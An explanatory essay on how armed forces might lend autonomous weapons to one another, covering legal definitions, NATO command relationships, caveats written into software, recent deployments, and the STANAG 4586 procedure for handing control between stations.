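# Lending autonomous weapons between armed forces: command, handover, human control and responsibility in city fighting

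## Autonomous weapons and what it means to lend one

An autonomous weapon system is a weapon that, once a person has activated it, can select and attack targets without further human action. Armed forces already field such weapons, mostly against missiles, radars and warships. They also field remotely operated systems, which are uncrewed machines that a person steers and fires over a link. States lend each other drone crews, take control of each other's uncrewed vehicles in trials, and supply drones to allied armed groups. Public records contain no case of one army lending another an autonomous ground weapon for a battle in a city. Any account of how such a loan would work therefore has to draw on trials, combat with remotely operated machines, and proposals, and has to specify what is handed over.

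### What makes a weapon autonomous

In *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law* (2026), the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), which promotes the law of armed conflict, defines autonomous weapons by function. Once activated, such a weapon strikes when its sensors detect heat, shape, movement, sound or a radio signal that matches a stored description, called the "target profile". The person who activated it does not choose the particular object it hits or the moment it strikes, and probably will not know either in advance. The weapon does not need artificial intelligence to meet this definition, which covers landmines and some of the rapid-fire guns that protect ships from incoming missiles.

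The ICRC's definition of autonomous weapons excludes those whose only autonomy lies in navigation or in locking on to a target that a person has already chosen. *Autonomous Artificial Intelligence in Armed Conflict* (Annett and Giordano, 2025), from the US National Defense University, similarly argues that autonomy belongs to particular functions and that one autonomous function does not make the whole system autonomous. A ground robot that finds its own way round rubble but fires only when a distant soldier presses a button is a remotely operated weapon.

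The US definition is close to the ICRC's. *Pentagon updates guidance for development, fielding and employment of autonomous weapon systems* (DefenseScoop, 2023) quotes it as including weapons that an operator can override, provided they can select and engage targets without further input, so supervision alone does not exclude a weapon. Sari (2026) points out that the US directive defines an operator as a person. This matters more now that militaries are interested in AI agents, software that plans and carries out steps toward a goal and may give tasks to other machines. If an agent selects a target and a robot fires at it, no operator in the directive's sense has selected the target.

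The Israeli Harpy is a fairly clear example of an autonomous weapon. Since the early 1990s it has been able to detect and destroy enemy radar emitters without an operator choosing which one to attack. By contrast, the American MQ-9 Reaper aircraft relies on a crew at a ground station to fly it, study its camera feed and release its weapons.

Some weapons can switch between control by a pilot and control by onboard software in a single flight. In June 2025 Ukraine sent quadcopters against Russian airfields in Operation Spiderweb. According to *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul*, published on the legal site Just Security, operators selected the final target groups on their screens, but each drone could adjust its path after losing the radio signal, rank targets with its onboard camera software and detonate on impact. Whether the drones were autonomous weapons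 while under software control is hard to settle, and depends on how narrowly the operators had chosen the targets. The Switchblade 600, an American munition that circles before it dives, is easier to classify. Earlier versions could pursue a target after the link failed, but a person had selected it, so they would fall outside the ICRC's definition.

The UN's Group of Governmental Experts on lethal autonomous weapons tried to draw this line in September 2026. According to an automatic United Nations transcript, its chair distinguished between a group of targets that the attacking personnel have identified, such as one particular formation, and a class of targets from which the system selects. A weapon counts as autonomous only in the second case. The chair also explained that the group's working characterisation depends on what a system can do, regardless of what its designers intended it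 for.

That reading affects loans. Just Security describes the Altius, a drone from the American company Anduril, as able to run an entire mission by itself, though in practice its operator still makes the final decision on each attack. American practice can treat such a drone as semi-autonomous. If capability is the test, it would seem to count as autonomous unless its design, and not just its orders, requires a person's approval. A borrower who controls a robot manually may therefore still have an autonomous weapon with its autonomous mode switched off.

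### Why the machine is a weapon and not a combatant

International humanitarian law, the law of armed conflict, gives combatant status to people. Article 4 of the Third Geneva Convention (1949) lists the categories of persons who become prisoners of war on capture. They include members of a party's armed forces and members of militias that have a responsible commander, wear a distinctive sign, carry arms openly and follow the laws of war. Article 43 of Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions (1977) describes armed forces as organised forces, groups and units under a command that answers to a party for its subordinates' conduct. These forces must have a disciplinary system that enforces the law. Their members, except medical personnel and chaplains, are combatants and have the right to take part directly in hostilities.

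Neither treaty mentions robots, but the conditions presuppose somebody who can receive an order, refuse it and face punishment. Bosch (2014), in *The International Humanitarian Law Notion of Direct Participation in Hostilities*, explains that combatant status brings authority to fight and immunity from prosecution for having fought. These are useful to the soldier at the control station but not to the machine.

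The ICRC classes autonomous weapons as weapons, subject to the same bans and legal reviews as any other. It objects to talk of the machine making a "decision", because a human decides to launch the weapon and carry out the attack, and must judge whether the attack is lawful. The GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), a negotiating draft by UN experts, similarly states that obligations bind states, parties to a conflict and individuals, and that nobody can transfer responsibility to a machine. A final report replaced that draft in September 2026.

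Lending a robot is thus legally different from lending an infantry company. The company's soldiers already have duties under the law, and they keep those duties wherever they fight. A robot has no legal duties of its own. The duties rest on whoever plans, decides on or carries out an attack with it, and on the states or armed groups they act for.

Civil wars complicate fighters' legal status but not their duties. The ICRC's online casebook explains that the law of non-international conflicts does not refer explicitly to combatants, mainly because states do not want to give anyone a right to fight them. A rebel who flies a borrowed drone may therefore be prosecuted simply for fighting, even if every strike was lawful under the rules on attack.

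### The three rules on attack

Distinction means that an attacker may aim only at enemy fighters and military objects, and never at civilians, civilian property, or soldiers who are wounded or surrendering. The ICRC's *Working Paper Submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026) gives the example of a civilian bus that carries troops for a while and then goes back to carrying passengers. Attackers may treat the bus as a military objective only while it carries troops. Someone watching a video feed might notice the change, but a weapon triggered by the shape of the bus would respond the same way before and after it.

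People are even harder for sensors to classify, because a soldier laying down a rifle and raising both hands can look, in sensor readings, like one about to shoulder a weapon and fire. For this reason the ICRC wants a treaty that bans autonomous weapons aimed at people and limits the rest to objects that are military by nature, such as tanks and radars. Existing law contains neither limit in that form, and states disagree about how much of these limits current rules already imply.

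Proportionality forbids an attack when the expected harm to civilians would be excessive compared with the concrete and direct military advantage. Suppose an enemy armoured vehicle stops outside an occupied block of flats. The vehicle is a lawful target, but attacking it with a munition that would also bring down the front of the building might be unlawful. The attacker also has to count foreseeable indirect harm, such as the loss of a water main under the road. The assessment can differ between midnight and noon because the number of people on the pavement changes. The user of an autonomous weapon has to make this comparison without knowing which vehicle will trigger the strike or where it will be.

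The rule on precautions requires attackers to check the target, choose a weapon and moment that spare civilians, warn them where circumstances permit, and call off the attack if it turns out to be unlawful. If children come out of a doorway while a munition is closing on a parked military truck, and the expected harm becomes excessive, the operator must do everything feasible to abort. The ICRC adds that the rule may require a commander to use another feasible weapon if it would let a person step in and reduce the harm, even if the autonomous weapon is faster or more convenient.

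All three rules raise a problem of timing because lawyers disagree about when an attack by an autonomous weapon begins. The ICRC holds that it begins at activation, because that is the last point at which a human necessarily makes an assessment. On this view, the person who activates the weapon must be satisfied that every strike it could make, anywhere in its area of operation and at any time while it is active, would comply with the rules, allowing for changes that person can reasonably foresee. That may be manageable on an empty stretch of sea, but on a shopping street so many things could trigger a strike that the ICRC would confine these weapons to places without civilians.

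### Four arrangements that people call lending

Loans of autonomous weapons can differ in who holds the machine, the controls (the station from which someone steers, fires or stops the weapon) and the software, including target profiles, settings and updates. The table sets out four basic forms of loan, which real agreements may combine.

| Arrangement | Who holds the machine | Who holds the controls | Who holds the software |
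|---|---|---|---|
| Machine sent with its crew | The lending state, on the receiver's ground | The lender's crew | The lending state |
| Machine handed to the receiver's crew | The receiver has it in hand; the lender still owns it | The receiver's crew | Normally the lender, which supplies settings and updates |
| Remote control taken by an ally for a time | The owner | The ally's operator, until control returns | The owner, though the ally's station needs compatible software |
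| Sale or gift | The receiver, as owner | The receiver's crew | The receiver has a working copy; the supplier or maker may keep the source code and updates |

Lending an autonomous weapon with its crew changes the least. The people firing it know its faults, and the receiving force gets a service, much as it would from a borrowed artillery battery. The export rules partly reflect this. The Arms Trade Treaty, which the ICRC counts among the agreements that govern trade in autonomous weapons, does not apply when a state moves arms abroad for its own use and keeps ownership of them. A robot sent with its own crew fits that exception, but one lent to a foreign crew fits it badly because the lender still owns the robot while somebody else uses it.

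Handing the weapon to the borrower's crew also means that its users may lack the lender's knowledge of it. This may be the most serious legal problem in lending an autonomous weapon. The ICRC holds that users must understand the sensors, the target profile and the likely errors in the conditions they face. Activating a weapon without knowing whether anything other than enemy military vehicles could trigger it would be an indiscriminate attack. A lender that keeps the target profile secret may therefore be handing over a weapon that the borrower cannot lawfully activate. Yet states guard this information. When Turkey joined the UN experts' text in September 2026, it stated for the record that nothing in the text should require states to share source code or training data.

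An ally can take remote control of a weapon for a time without anyone shipping it, so operators in two different armies may direct the same machine on the same day. If the system is remotely operated, an identifiable person still directs each shot. Handing over an autonomous weapon that is already active is more awkward, because the incoming operator inherits an attack that someone else assessed. If the ICRC is right about activation, the first operator's judgement covers the later strikes, but the second operator may be the only person able to stop them.

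A sale or gift transfers ownership, so the receiver can use the weapon in later wars that the supplier never had in mind. But the receiver may still depend on the manufacturer for updates that let the weapon recognise new vehicles or keep its communications link working.

### Command of a force and control of a machine

Command is the authority to give a force's members orders and the duty to answer for what they do. Control of a machine is the ability to direct it, to make it move, shoot or stop. The US Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2012), a directive since replaced, reflects this difference by listing separately those who authorise a weapon's use, those who direct its use and those who operate it. It also requires designers to guard against loss of control to "unauthorized parties". An enemy who breaks into the weapon's communications link has control of the weapon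 without any authority.

The reverse is more common. When jamming cuts the link, the commander keeps full authority over the unit but can no longer control the robot. Under the 2012 directive, if a semi-autonomous weapon on an uncrewed vehicle lost communications, it was not allowed to select targets that an authorised operator had not already chosen. In effect, the designers fixed in advance what the machine would do while nobody could direct it.

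Military vocabulary blurs the distinction between command and control. "Operational control" and "tactical control" are degrees of delegated command over units, and neither term describes who operates a machine. In the debate over autonomous weapons, "human control" means the judgement and limits that people apply to a weapon's use. An AI agent could control a machine in the technical sense, since software can send a robot its route and, if someone permits it, the order to fire. But the UN experts' 2025 draft called for a responsible chain of human command, and an agent cannot hold command because it is not responsible for anyone's conduct and cannot be held to account.

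In a loan, one party can have authority over a weapon while another has the ability to fire it, even without jamming or hacking. Suppose a lender's crew brings an armed robot to a battalion clearing a district. The battalion commander has authority to assign the robot to a junction, but the crew have the only control station, and their own government has instructed them not to fire there. The commander can order the robot to the junction but cannot make it shoot. If the battalion's own soldiers take over the station, they can fire it. The lender's instructions then restrict them only if their own state has agreed to that or the lender has built the restriction into the software.

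## Who commands a machine lent to another force

A battalion commander who borrows an armed robot and its crew gains only the authority the lending state has agreed to give. NATO's *AJP-01*, the alliance's main statement of military doctrine, defines five degrees of command, each giving a different amount of authority over forces. None of the definitions mentions robots, so applying them to a lent machine takes some interpretation.

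### What each degree of command allows

Full command covers everything from battle orders to administration. It exists only within a nation's own forces, so no NATO commander has full command over another nation's soldiers. Likewise, under the US Joint Chiefs of Staff's *Multinational Operations* (2019), the president cannot give up national command of US forces, no matter who directs them in the field.

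States lend narrower powers instead. Operational command lets the receiving commander assign missions, deploy units and reassign forces. Operational control lets the commander direct forces in specific missions, usually within limits of function, time or place. Tactical command lets the commander set tasks within a mission that a higher authority has assigned. Tactical control covers only the detailed and usually local direction of movements that a task requires.

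Suppose a state lends a unit of six armed ground robots with their crew, one control station, a vehicle that relays the radio signal, and a repair team. The table applies NATO's definitions to that unit. The columns on software and fire are inferences, because neither subject appears in the definitions.

| Degree of command | Assign tasks | Move the unit | Split it up | Change its software | Order fire |
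|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full command (lending state only) | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Operational command | Yes, including new missions | Yes | Yes | Only if the lender agrees | Yes, within the lender's limits |
| Operational control | Yes, for the agreed missions | Yes | Only if the lender agrees | Only if the lender agrees | Yes, within those missions and the lender's limits |
| Tactical command | Yes, within a mission set from above | Yes | The definition grants no such power | Only if the lender agrees | Probably, as part of a task |
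| Tactical control | No | Yes, locally | No | No | Unclear |

A commander with operational control could not send two of the robots and the relay vehicle to help another company. NATO's *Allied Joint Doctrine for the Conduct of Operations* (2025) explains that a contributed force must stay intact unless the parties agree otherwise, partly because its elements depend on each other and on shared supplies. This reasoning applies well to robots, since the four robots left behind might lose their link when the relay left, and the other company would have nobody to repair a broken track.

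Software changes are harder to classify. Setting a new patrol boundary is close to giving an order, while installing the manufacturer's latest version is close to maintenance, which normally stays with the lender. Changing the target profile fits neither category. A receiving commander might argue that setting the robots to attack lorries as well as tanks is just a new task. The lender could reply that it had tested and legally reviewed a weapon that attacks tanks, and that this is now a different weapon. The lender probably has the better argument, but the loan agreement should settle the question because NATO's definitions do not.

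A U.S. Army summary of command relationships defines "tactical control" more broadly than NATO does, including authority to direct "the application of force". An American officer and a Polish one could therefore agree on tactical control of the six robots and then disagree about whether it included authority to order them to fire. The Joint Chiefs of Staff tell American commanders in a multinational force to follow any multinational doctrine that the United States has ratified, which would favour NATO's meaning. But a coalition formed in a hurry may have no shared doctrine. Even within NATO, France recorded a reservation to *AJP-3.2*, the doctrine for land operations, because the document did not mention that the land commander exercises operational control over assigned forces.

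All these terms describe authority over units with people in them. If the lender hands over the robots without a crew, there is no foreign officer to receive a task and no foreign unit to place under operational control. The robots become equipment in the borrower's unit, whose soldiers are already under their own state's full command.

### How authority passes to the receiving commander

NATO distinguishes between transferring authority, which moves a force from one chain of command to another, and delegating it, which passes authority down within one chain. Lending a crewed robot unit to a NATO operation would involve both.

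The North Atlantic Council, where member states take NATO's decisions, first approves the operation, and states offer forces. NATO or the contributing state then certifies each force by checking its training, equipment and communications, whether it can work with others in English, and which national caveats apply. These caveats are limits that a state places on what its forces may do under somebody else's command. Software is not on NATO's checklist, but certification would be the natural time for a lender to explain what its robots' software can do and who may alter it.

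The lending state has to finish training its people before the transfer. Once NATO's Council has approved the operation plan and ordered its execution, NATO's military headquarters issues an activation order. In the transfer of authority, the lending state then hands the unit to the Supreme Allied Commander Europe, NATO's top operational commander, either where the unit embarks or at an assembly area NATO has chosen. The supreme commander decides who will exercise authority at lower levels, and it passes down to the corps, the brigade and perhaps the battalion. The last step is to integrate the unit into the formation it will fight with.

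No commander in this sequence can pass on more authority than they received. If the lending state gives NATO operational control of the robots in one city until the end of March, a corps commander cannot let a brigade use them outside that city or after March. Commanders can also change the conditions they have set for subordinates, or take authority back before the mission ends. The lending state can withdraw too. The American president, for instance, may end US participation in a multinational operation at any time.

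The technical handover of the robots between control stations may happen before or after the formal transfer of authority over them, or not at all if the lender's crew keeps operating them.

The crew answers to two chains of command throughout the loan. NATO leaves transferred personnel under the full command of their own states, including for discipline. If an operator refuses to fire because of an instruction from home, the receiving commander may well have grounds to complain, but only the operator's own state can punish the refusal.

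Armies have managed such arrangements with human soldiers. In the Gulf War of 1991, France placed its Daguet Division, with about 10,000 troops and 3,000 vehicles, under the operational control of the American general Gary Luck. Six days later, Luck put a brigade of the US 82nd Airborne Division under French operational control to strengthen the attack on the town of As Salman. American paratroopers then served under a French division within an American corps, while each government kept national command of its own troops. A lent robot unit could fit into the same structure, but it might not be able to ask what an unclear order meant or notice that an order conflicted with one from home, as a paratrooper could.

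### Which limits a machine can apply

Rules of engagement are orders on when and how a military may use force. A lending state limits what a receiving commander does with its troops mainly through these rules and through caveats. NATO allows states to attach conditions on function, time and location when they transfer forces.

Software can enforce conditions of time and place fairly easily. The lender's technicians could set the robot's weapon to switch off outside a boundary on its map or after a set hour. They could also require a person to approve every shot. Software could restrict the type of target too, but only as reliably as the robot's sensors can recognise it.

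Limits on function are much harder to apply. Suppose the lending state allows its robots to escort supply convoys but forbids them to take part in assaults. A convoy may have to fight its way down a street that the enemy holds, and an assault may begin with vehicles driving down the same street. The route, speed and gunfire could look identical in the robot's data, so somebody who knows the commander's plan has to decide whether the operation is an escort or an assault.

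Other limits inherently require judgement. An order to fire only at people who show hostile intent requires the operator to interpret behaviour. Proportionality requires an assessment that can change while the robot waits at a corner. If a caveat requires approval from the capital in politically sensitive cases, someone must decide which cases are sensitive. An engineer could write a crude version of each rule, such as forbidding fire within 200 metres of a hospital, but a person would still have to handle the cases it gets wrong.

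Cherry and Johnson, writing in 2020 as military law professors at the US Naval War College, were less concerned. *Maintaining Command and Control (C2) of Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* concludes that existing law and responsible state policy provide enough command and control for these weapons. It compares an autonomous system with a Marine platoon. Both have some freedom in how they carry out a mission, but work within limits that others set beforehand. The platoon's limits are the law of war, rules of engagement and standing procedures. A self-driving car, the paper's example of a machine, may have geographic limits, protection against hacking, and mechanisms that return control to a person.

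The comparison between a lent robot and a lent platoon works for limits that can be stated completely in advance, but less well when two sets of instructions conflict. NATO expects commanders to refer disagreements they cannot resolve up the chain of command, perhaps as far as the strategic level. A platoon leader can recognise such a disagreement and refer it, but a robot with the lender's boundary in its settings will just stop there, and the receiving commander may not learn why.

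A caveat written into a robot's software can also be too strict for the lender's own purposes. Suppose the lending state has forbidden fire across a river, and an allied patrol comes under attack on the far bank. The lender's government might agree at once to lift the restriction, but the robot could not fire to help the patrol unless someone with that government's authority was on call and able to change the setting. States already post national command staff alongside multinational headquarters, partly to pass on their governments' views. A state that lends robots would need a member of that staff to understand the software or work beside someone who does.

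### Ukraine's drone teams in the Middle East

In March 2026 Ukraine sent specialists to help five states, under arrangements far less clear than NATO's. Iran was attacking its Gulf neighbours with Shahed drones, which cost much less than the missiles those states were using to shoot them down. Military Times reported on 20 March that President Volodymyr Zelenskyy had sent teams to the United Arab Emirates, Saudi Arabia, Qatar, Kuwait and Jordan. Zelenskyy told journalists that 228 Ukrainian specialists were in the region, and said they concentrated on the drones while local air defence units dealt with ballistic missiles.

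Rustem Umerov, the secretary of Ukraine's National Security and Defence Council, gave the only public indication of who was in charge. He wrote that the specialists were working "under the coordination of" his council, according to CNA's *Ukraine deploys units to five Middle East countries to intercept drones*. He said interception units were protecting civilian sites and critical infrastructure with Ukrainian technology and would expand the area they covered. He also said that partner states were consulting the teams.

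That suggests Kyiv kept a national chain of command over its people, as NATO members do, but it does not show who ordered a particular interception. A Ukrainian crew might have fired on instructions from a host's air defence centre or under standing orders from Kyiv. Some teams may only have advised local crews. The hosts probably had some say, because interceptors fly in the same airspace as the hosts' own aircraft and missiles. Neither news report describes the authority Kyiv gave the host states, the limits it set, or how much of each interception the software handled.

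The word "coordination" does little to clarify who was in command. In NATO doctrine, an officer with coordinating authority can require others to consult but cannot make them agree. Umerov may have meant something stronger, and neither Ukraine nor any of the five host states belongs to NATO. Zelenskyy said that Ukrainian specialists had gone to an American base in Jordan, so three governments might have had an interest in what one team did. President Donald Trump denied that the United States needed Ukraine's help against drones.

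By late April the Emirates were also buying interceptors. Intelligence Online's *Abu Dhabi s'offre l'exclusivité des intercepteurs ukrainiens de Shahed* (2026) reported that they had secured exclusive Gulf rights to the Ukrainian company Skyfall's interceptors for Shahed drones, ahead of Saudi Arabia and Qatar. It also reported that the first deliveries were hampered by a critical shortage of operators and incomplete integration. If the report is right, Abu Dhabi had acquired more authority over the machines than it could use. Ukrainian crews would have eased the shortage, but they would also have been under their own government's instructions.

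### The planned American command for autonomous warfare

The United States has a similar problem among its own forces, because the organisations that build and prepare robot units may not command them in battle. MeriTalk's *Hegseth Unveils Plans for Autonomous Warfare Command* reported that on 30 September 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth announced a new command with "service-like authorities". These are powers over staff, money and purchasing similar to those of the Army or Navy. Project Agincourt, a preparatory effort, is supposed to have the command operating by 1 October 2027.

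Hegseth's founding memo, quoted by Military Times, tasks the Autonomous Warfare Command with integrating forces from the services "in support of geographic combatant commanders", the four-star officers who lead US forces in regions such as the Middle East and the Pacific. Under that wording, the regional commander would direct an Army robot company in battle, and the new command would be more like a lender. Its final role could be larger, because Vincent (2026), in *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*, quotes an approved mission statement that includes delivering "persistent combat power", which could mean supplying forces or commanding them. Hegseth had asked for a plan by 30 October setting out the command relationships and each service's contribution.

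Several organisations would share the work of building and preparing the machines. According to an analysis in the National Law Review, the Pentagon's office for unmanned systems leads development of the technology. A joint task force handles operational testing, training and deployment, while the services' own purchasing offices would spend most of the money. Myers and Tucker (2026) report in *Hegseth, service secretaries discuss ‘generational change’ of Autonomous Warfare Command* that each service will also create a component command.

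The Army moved first, on 1 October, when its acting secretary, Adam Telle, ordered the creation of an Army Futures and Autonomous Systems Command. He also told officials to put one office in charge of buying the Army's priority autonomous systems, and to add drone and robotics specialists to all applicable units. He wanted the Army to field systems including robotic combat vehicles and machines that clear minefields by fiscal year 2028. He did not explain in the memo how the Army's command would fit under the Pentagon's, and an Army spokesperson had nothing to add when Military Times asked.

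If one of these new robot companies in the Middle East were attached to a Marine unit, the Marines might have operational control, but under the U.S. Army's rules the company's parent unit would keep administrative control, which the Army cannot hand to another service. If the Marines needed a new target profile by morning, they might have to ask the Army, the purchasing office or the new command. Foreign borrowers would have much the same difficulty. Lending within one country has the advantage that every chain of command leads to the defence secretary and the president, who can settle a dispute, whereas two allied states have no such common superior.

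The new command's strength will depend largely on Congress. Vincent writes that creating a new combatant command requires legislation, but the National Law Review analysis cites an existing law that lets the president create one and notify Congress within 60 days. The analysis also cites US Space Command, which Trump re-established in 2019, and that precedent supports its reading. The Senate would still have to confirm a four-star commander. Independent budget and purchasing powers, like those Congress gave US Special Operations Command in 1987, would probably need a new law.

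Senators had already proposed a similar command. In June 2026, *Senators want a new robot warfare-focused combatant command* (Novelly, 2026) reported that the Senate Armed Services Committee had put a four-star robot warfare command into its version of the annual defence bill. The command would have its own budget line and authority to test equipment, but more limited purchasing powers than Hegseth wants. The House version does not include one. In early December, Defense Daily's *Pentagon Sets Milestones For Establishing AUTOWARCOM, As NDAA Support Looks Tenuous* described support for the command in the final bill as shaky.

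The Pentagon is going ahead anyway. A memo of 30 November calls for talks with Congress on the command's powers by the end of December and a nominee for commander by 7 January 2027. According to the memo, the defence secretary can delegate existing powers if Congress does not act. The command could then have a four-star commander and a mission, while its machines, money and people still belonged mainly to the services.

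### Should allies publish when their machines may fire?

Telling allies about caveats one operation at a time may be too slow when machines react in seconds. In Global Security Review's *Allied Autonomy Is Creating a New Seam in Extended Deterrence* (2026), independent researcher Burak Oktenli proposes that each ally publish a standing "national authority profile". The profile would state what kinds of attack the ally's autonomous systems may carry out, when a human must review an attack, and how to recall a system before it strikes. Allies would also agree on a tested procedure for halting any machine in the coalition, whichever state owned it.

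Oktenli is concerned with deterrence. In a mixed force, one state's system might fire at an approaching boat while another's held back. The first state could then draw its allies into a crisis before their ministers had spoken to each other. The AUKUS navies (of Australia, Britain and the United States) have shown in trials that they can control one another's autonomous craft, so allies may soon need to know each other's rules in some detail.

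A standard profile of the caveats on a lent machine would be useful to the receiving commander. NATO already expects commanders to know the caveats on the forces they receive, and a standard format would make those caveats easier to compare. The profile would help most with rules that software can apply, such as a requirement for human approval. It would help less with a rule requiring human review whenever civilian harm might be excessive, because it is unclear how the machine would detect such cases.

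Publication is the weak part of the proposal. Oktenli warns that an adversary could shape its provocations so that one ally's machines would respond and another's would not, and a published profile would make such differences easier to find. He could fairly reply that opponents will learn the rules anyway by watching the machines, and that allies with compatible rules would leave fewer differences to exploit. But the rules are not compatible yet, and it seems better to remove the differences before publishing the profiles.

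Allies could exchange the detailed profiles confidentially, for example when NATO certifies a force, and publish only general commitments, such as a promise that a person can always recall the machine. The common halting procedure needs even more protection, because an enemy who obtained it might be able to stop every robot in the coalition at once.

### What gives a machine a nationality

Oktenli's profiles assume that each machine clearly belongs to one state, but in Air University's *Autonomous Systems, National ROE, and Legal Frameworks in Coalition Mosaic Warfare*, planners at US Air Force headquarters ask researchers to work out what legally defines an autonomous system's nationality. The question arises from a plan to combine sensors, decision-makers and weapons from several countries and rearrange them quickly in battle. One country's radar might find a target for another country's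 drone, with an officer from a third approving the strike.

The planners' page summarises one partial answer, a 2025 thesis on crewless ships by Lieutenant Commander Lars Okmark. Under the law of the sea, a ship should have a proper crew and a master, so the nationality of a ship with neither is uncertain. Okmark warns that other states might mistake a crewless naval vessel's actions in contested waters for aggression. He wants states to agree on how to classify these ships and recognise their flags.

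Ground robots have no equivalent of a ship's flag, and several facts could bear on whose forces a lent robot belongs to. The lending state may own the robot and have written its software, while the receiving state's soldiers operate it under a commander from a third country. If the lender's crew stays with the robot, it makes sense to treat it as part of the lender's forces, just as the American paratroopers of 1991 remained part of the American forces while under French control. Once the receiving state's soldiers take over, they follow their own state's rules of engagement, whoever owns the robot, unless their state has agreed otherwise. Responsibility for unlawful harm depends on separate legal tests of whose conduct it was.

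Throughout the loan of a ground robot, a coalition needs to know which state's rules bind the person who activates the weapon and who can order that person to stop. It may not need to give the robot a nationality. Crewless warships do need one, because a ship's legal position at sea depends on having a flag state, even when there is no fighting.

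## How control passes from one control station to another

Handover, the technical passing of a machine's control between stations, works only if the borrower's station can connect to the lent machine. NATO's standard for connecting stations to drones is STANAG 4586. (A STANAG is an agreement among member states to follow a common specification.) NATO defined the standard's messages in a draft third edition, and some details may have changed in the later edition, *STANAG 4586* (2017). The standard covers only aircraft, so applying it to ground robots takes some interpretation.

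### The vehicle, the link, the station and the translator

A drone carries a radio terminal and a payload, which may be a camera, a radar or a weapon. A second terminal at the other end of the link connects to the control station. This terminal and the station need not be in the same place, and the station can be aboard an aircraft.

Each manufacturer's drone has its own command language, so a station built for one model normally cannot fly another. NATO's solution divides the station's work in two. The core station sends and receives standard messages, such as a "vehicle steering command". Translation software, called the "vehicle specific module", converts them into the commands that a particular drone uses. The module can run in the station, on the drone or partly on each, and NATO expects the drone's manufacturer to supply it.

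A standard control station may not be enough for a borrower. Technicians may have to install and test the lender's module in every station that will control the lent machine. They can skip this step only if the machine handles NATO's messages itself and both sides have compatible radio terminals.

The module also handles anything that needs an immediate reaction, because NATO does not guarantee how fast messages travel between the module and the core station. The core station alone may take up to a second to send a steering command. That delay hardly matters when a drone is flying between points on a map, but a soldier steering a robot round a parked car would notice it. Designers can connect the joystick directly to the module for manual control.

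For information specific to one model, the module can show the manufacturer's own pages on the borrower's screen, much as a browser shows a website. In NATO's example, a light warns of trouble in the second engine, the operator clicks on it, and the module supplies a detailed engine display. The borrower's crew may therefore see one of these pages for the first time when something has gone wrong. The standard does not cover training, and NATO acknowledges that compliance alone does not make two systems fully interoperable.

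### Five levels of access

NATO divides access to a drone into five levels. The right-hand column of the table applies them to an armed ground robot lent to a battalion.

| Level | What the station can do | Equivalent for a lent robot |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Receive sensor data indirectly | The lender's station forwards the robot's video to the battalion |
| 2 | Receive sensor data directly from the vehicle | The video goes straight from the robot to the battalion's screen |
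| 3 | Control or monitor the payload | The battalion's operator turns the camera or aims the weapon |
| 4 | Control or monitor the vehicle, except for launch and recovery | The battalion's operator drives the robot |
| 5 | Control or monitor launch and recovery | The battalion's crew deploys the robot and brings it back in |

The levels are independent. A station with level 4 control can steer the vehicle without being able to move its camera, and a station needs separate permission for each payload. In principle, a lender could let the battalion drive the robot while the lender's crew kept control of the gun.

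Under NATO's rules, a station that controls a payload loses control of it if the station controlling the vehicle specifically requests it. The rule makes sense for an aircraft, whose pilot may urgently need to stop a payload from endangering the flight. In a loan, it would let the battalion's driver take the gun from the lender's gunner. To prevent this, the lender would need a further safeguard outside the standard message exchange.

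The standard also covers weapons less well than cameras. NATO's draft includes a message for managing "stores", a category that covers weapons, but elsewhere the draft states that common formats for weapons delivery do not yet exist and that such payloads should use messages specific to the vehicle. Two stations that comply with the standard might therefore pass control of a camera easily but still need the manufacturer's module to fire a weapon. Apart from a few basic flight modes, the standard leaves launch and recovery to that module too.

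### A handover step by step

Suppose a lender's crew has driven a robot to the edge of a district, and the battalion's station is to control it overnight. If the robot used NATO's drone messages, their definitions imply roughly this order:

1. The battalion's station broadcasts an "authorisation request" to find out what is available. The robot's module replies to authorised stations with an "authorisation response" for each vehicle or payload that it can offer.
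2. The station sends a "field configuration request". The module replies with the commands that the robot supports, the highest and lowest values it accepts, and the limits that should trigger a warning. A "configuration complete" message ends the exchange.
3. The station sends a second authorisation request, this time for a particular robot. It specifies the level, the payload if there is one, and whether the station wants to control or only to monitor.
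4. The lender's station gives up control, using the same type of message with its mode set to "relinquish/handoff". The module then grants control to the battalion's station.
5. If the robot has a single directional antenna, it cannot talk to both stations at once. The lender's station sends a "data link transition coordination" message with the battalion's radio frequencies, the position of its antenna and a time limit for the switch.
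6. The module issues a "handover status report", which describes the handover as in progress, successful or failed.
7. In the morning the two stations go through the same exchange with their roles reversed.

The configuration exchange in the second step matches the new station to the robot, but does not compare the new station's controls with those on the old one. If no configuration reply arrives, the new station displays the full range of values for a setting, including any the robot cannot use. A careful crew would treat a missing reply as a reason to stop.

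In the fourth step, the module normally refuses control to a second station while the first has it. The second station can still take control by asserting override, unless the first is asserting it too. The lender might need an override to stop a robot that the battalion was misusing, and the battalion might need one to move a robot that was blocking a street while the lender's crew was out of contact. NATO's messages make an override possible, but the loan agreement would have to settle who may use it and when.

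Every vehicle and station has an identification number that begins with a code for its country. Stations can receive each other's authorisation exchanges, so a third station on the network can track which station controls which vehicle. If somebody recorded these messages, an investigator could establish which country's station controlled a vehicle at a given time. The record would not show who was operating the station or whose orders that person was following.

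### Why the owner and the controller are separate entries

INTERACT, a research project paid for by the European Commission, tried to extend this kind of handover to machines on land, at sea and in the air. Müller, Segor and colleagues describe its proposed control station in *Interoperability of armed forces unmanned systems*. The station would list every available machine, with separate entries for its owner and its controller. The part of the design that manages handovers includes both entries, along with the request and the authorisation. Sensor data has a further entry, the "viewer", because a station may receive a robot's video without controlling anything.

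The paper gives no reason for separating owner from controller, but the separation is useful when a robot is lent. Suppose the Netherlands lends a robot to a German battalion for a night, and a nearby Swedish company receives its video. The Netherlands remains the owner throughout. The controller changes from a Dutch station to a German one at dusk and back at dawn, and the Swedish company is only a viewer.

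If the system had only one entry for "whose robot this is", it could not show both which country owns the robot and which country controls it. If the entry showed the Netherlands, a German patrol in the robot's path might call the Dutch station, which could no longer stop it. If it showed Germany, nobody could tell from the screen where to return the robot or whose permission a further handover might need. NATO's drone standard also separates ownership from control. A drone's identification message includes the country that owns it, while the authorisation messages establish which station controls it.

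Neither entry shows who has command, which may belong to a different state from the one at the controls. A coalition would need a third entry for the commander, which INTERACT's handover component does not list.

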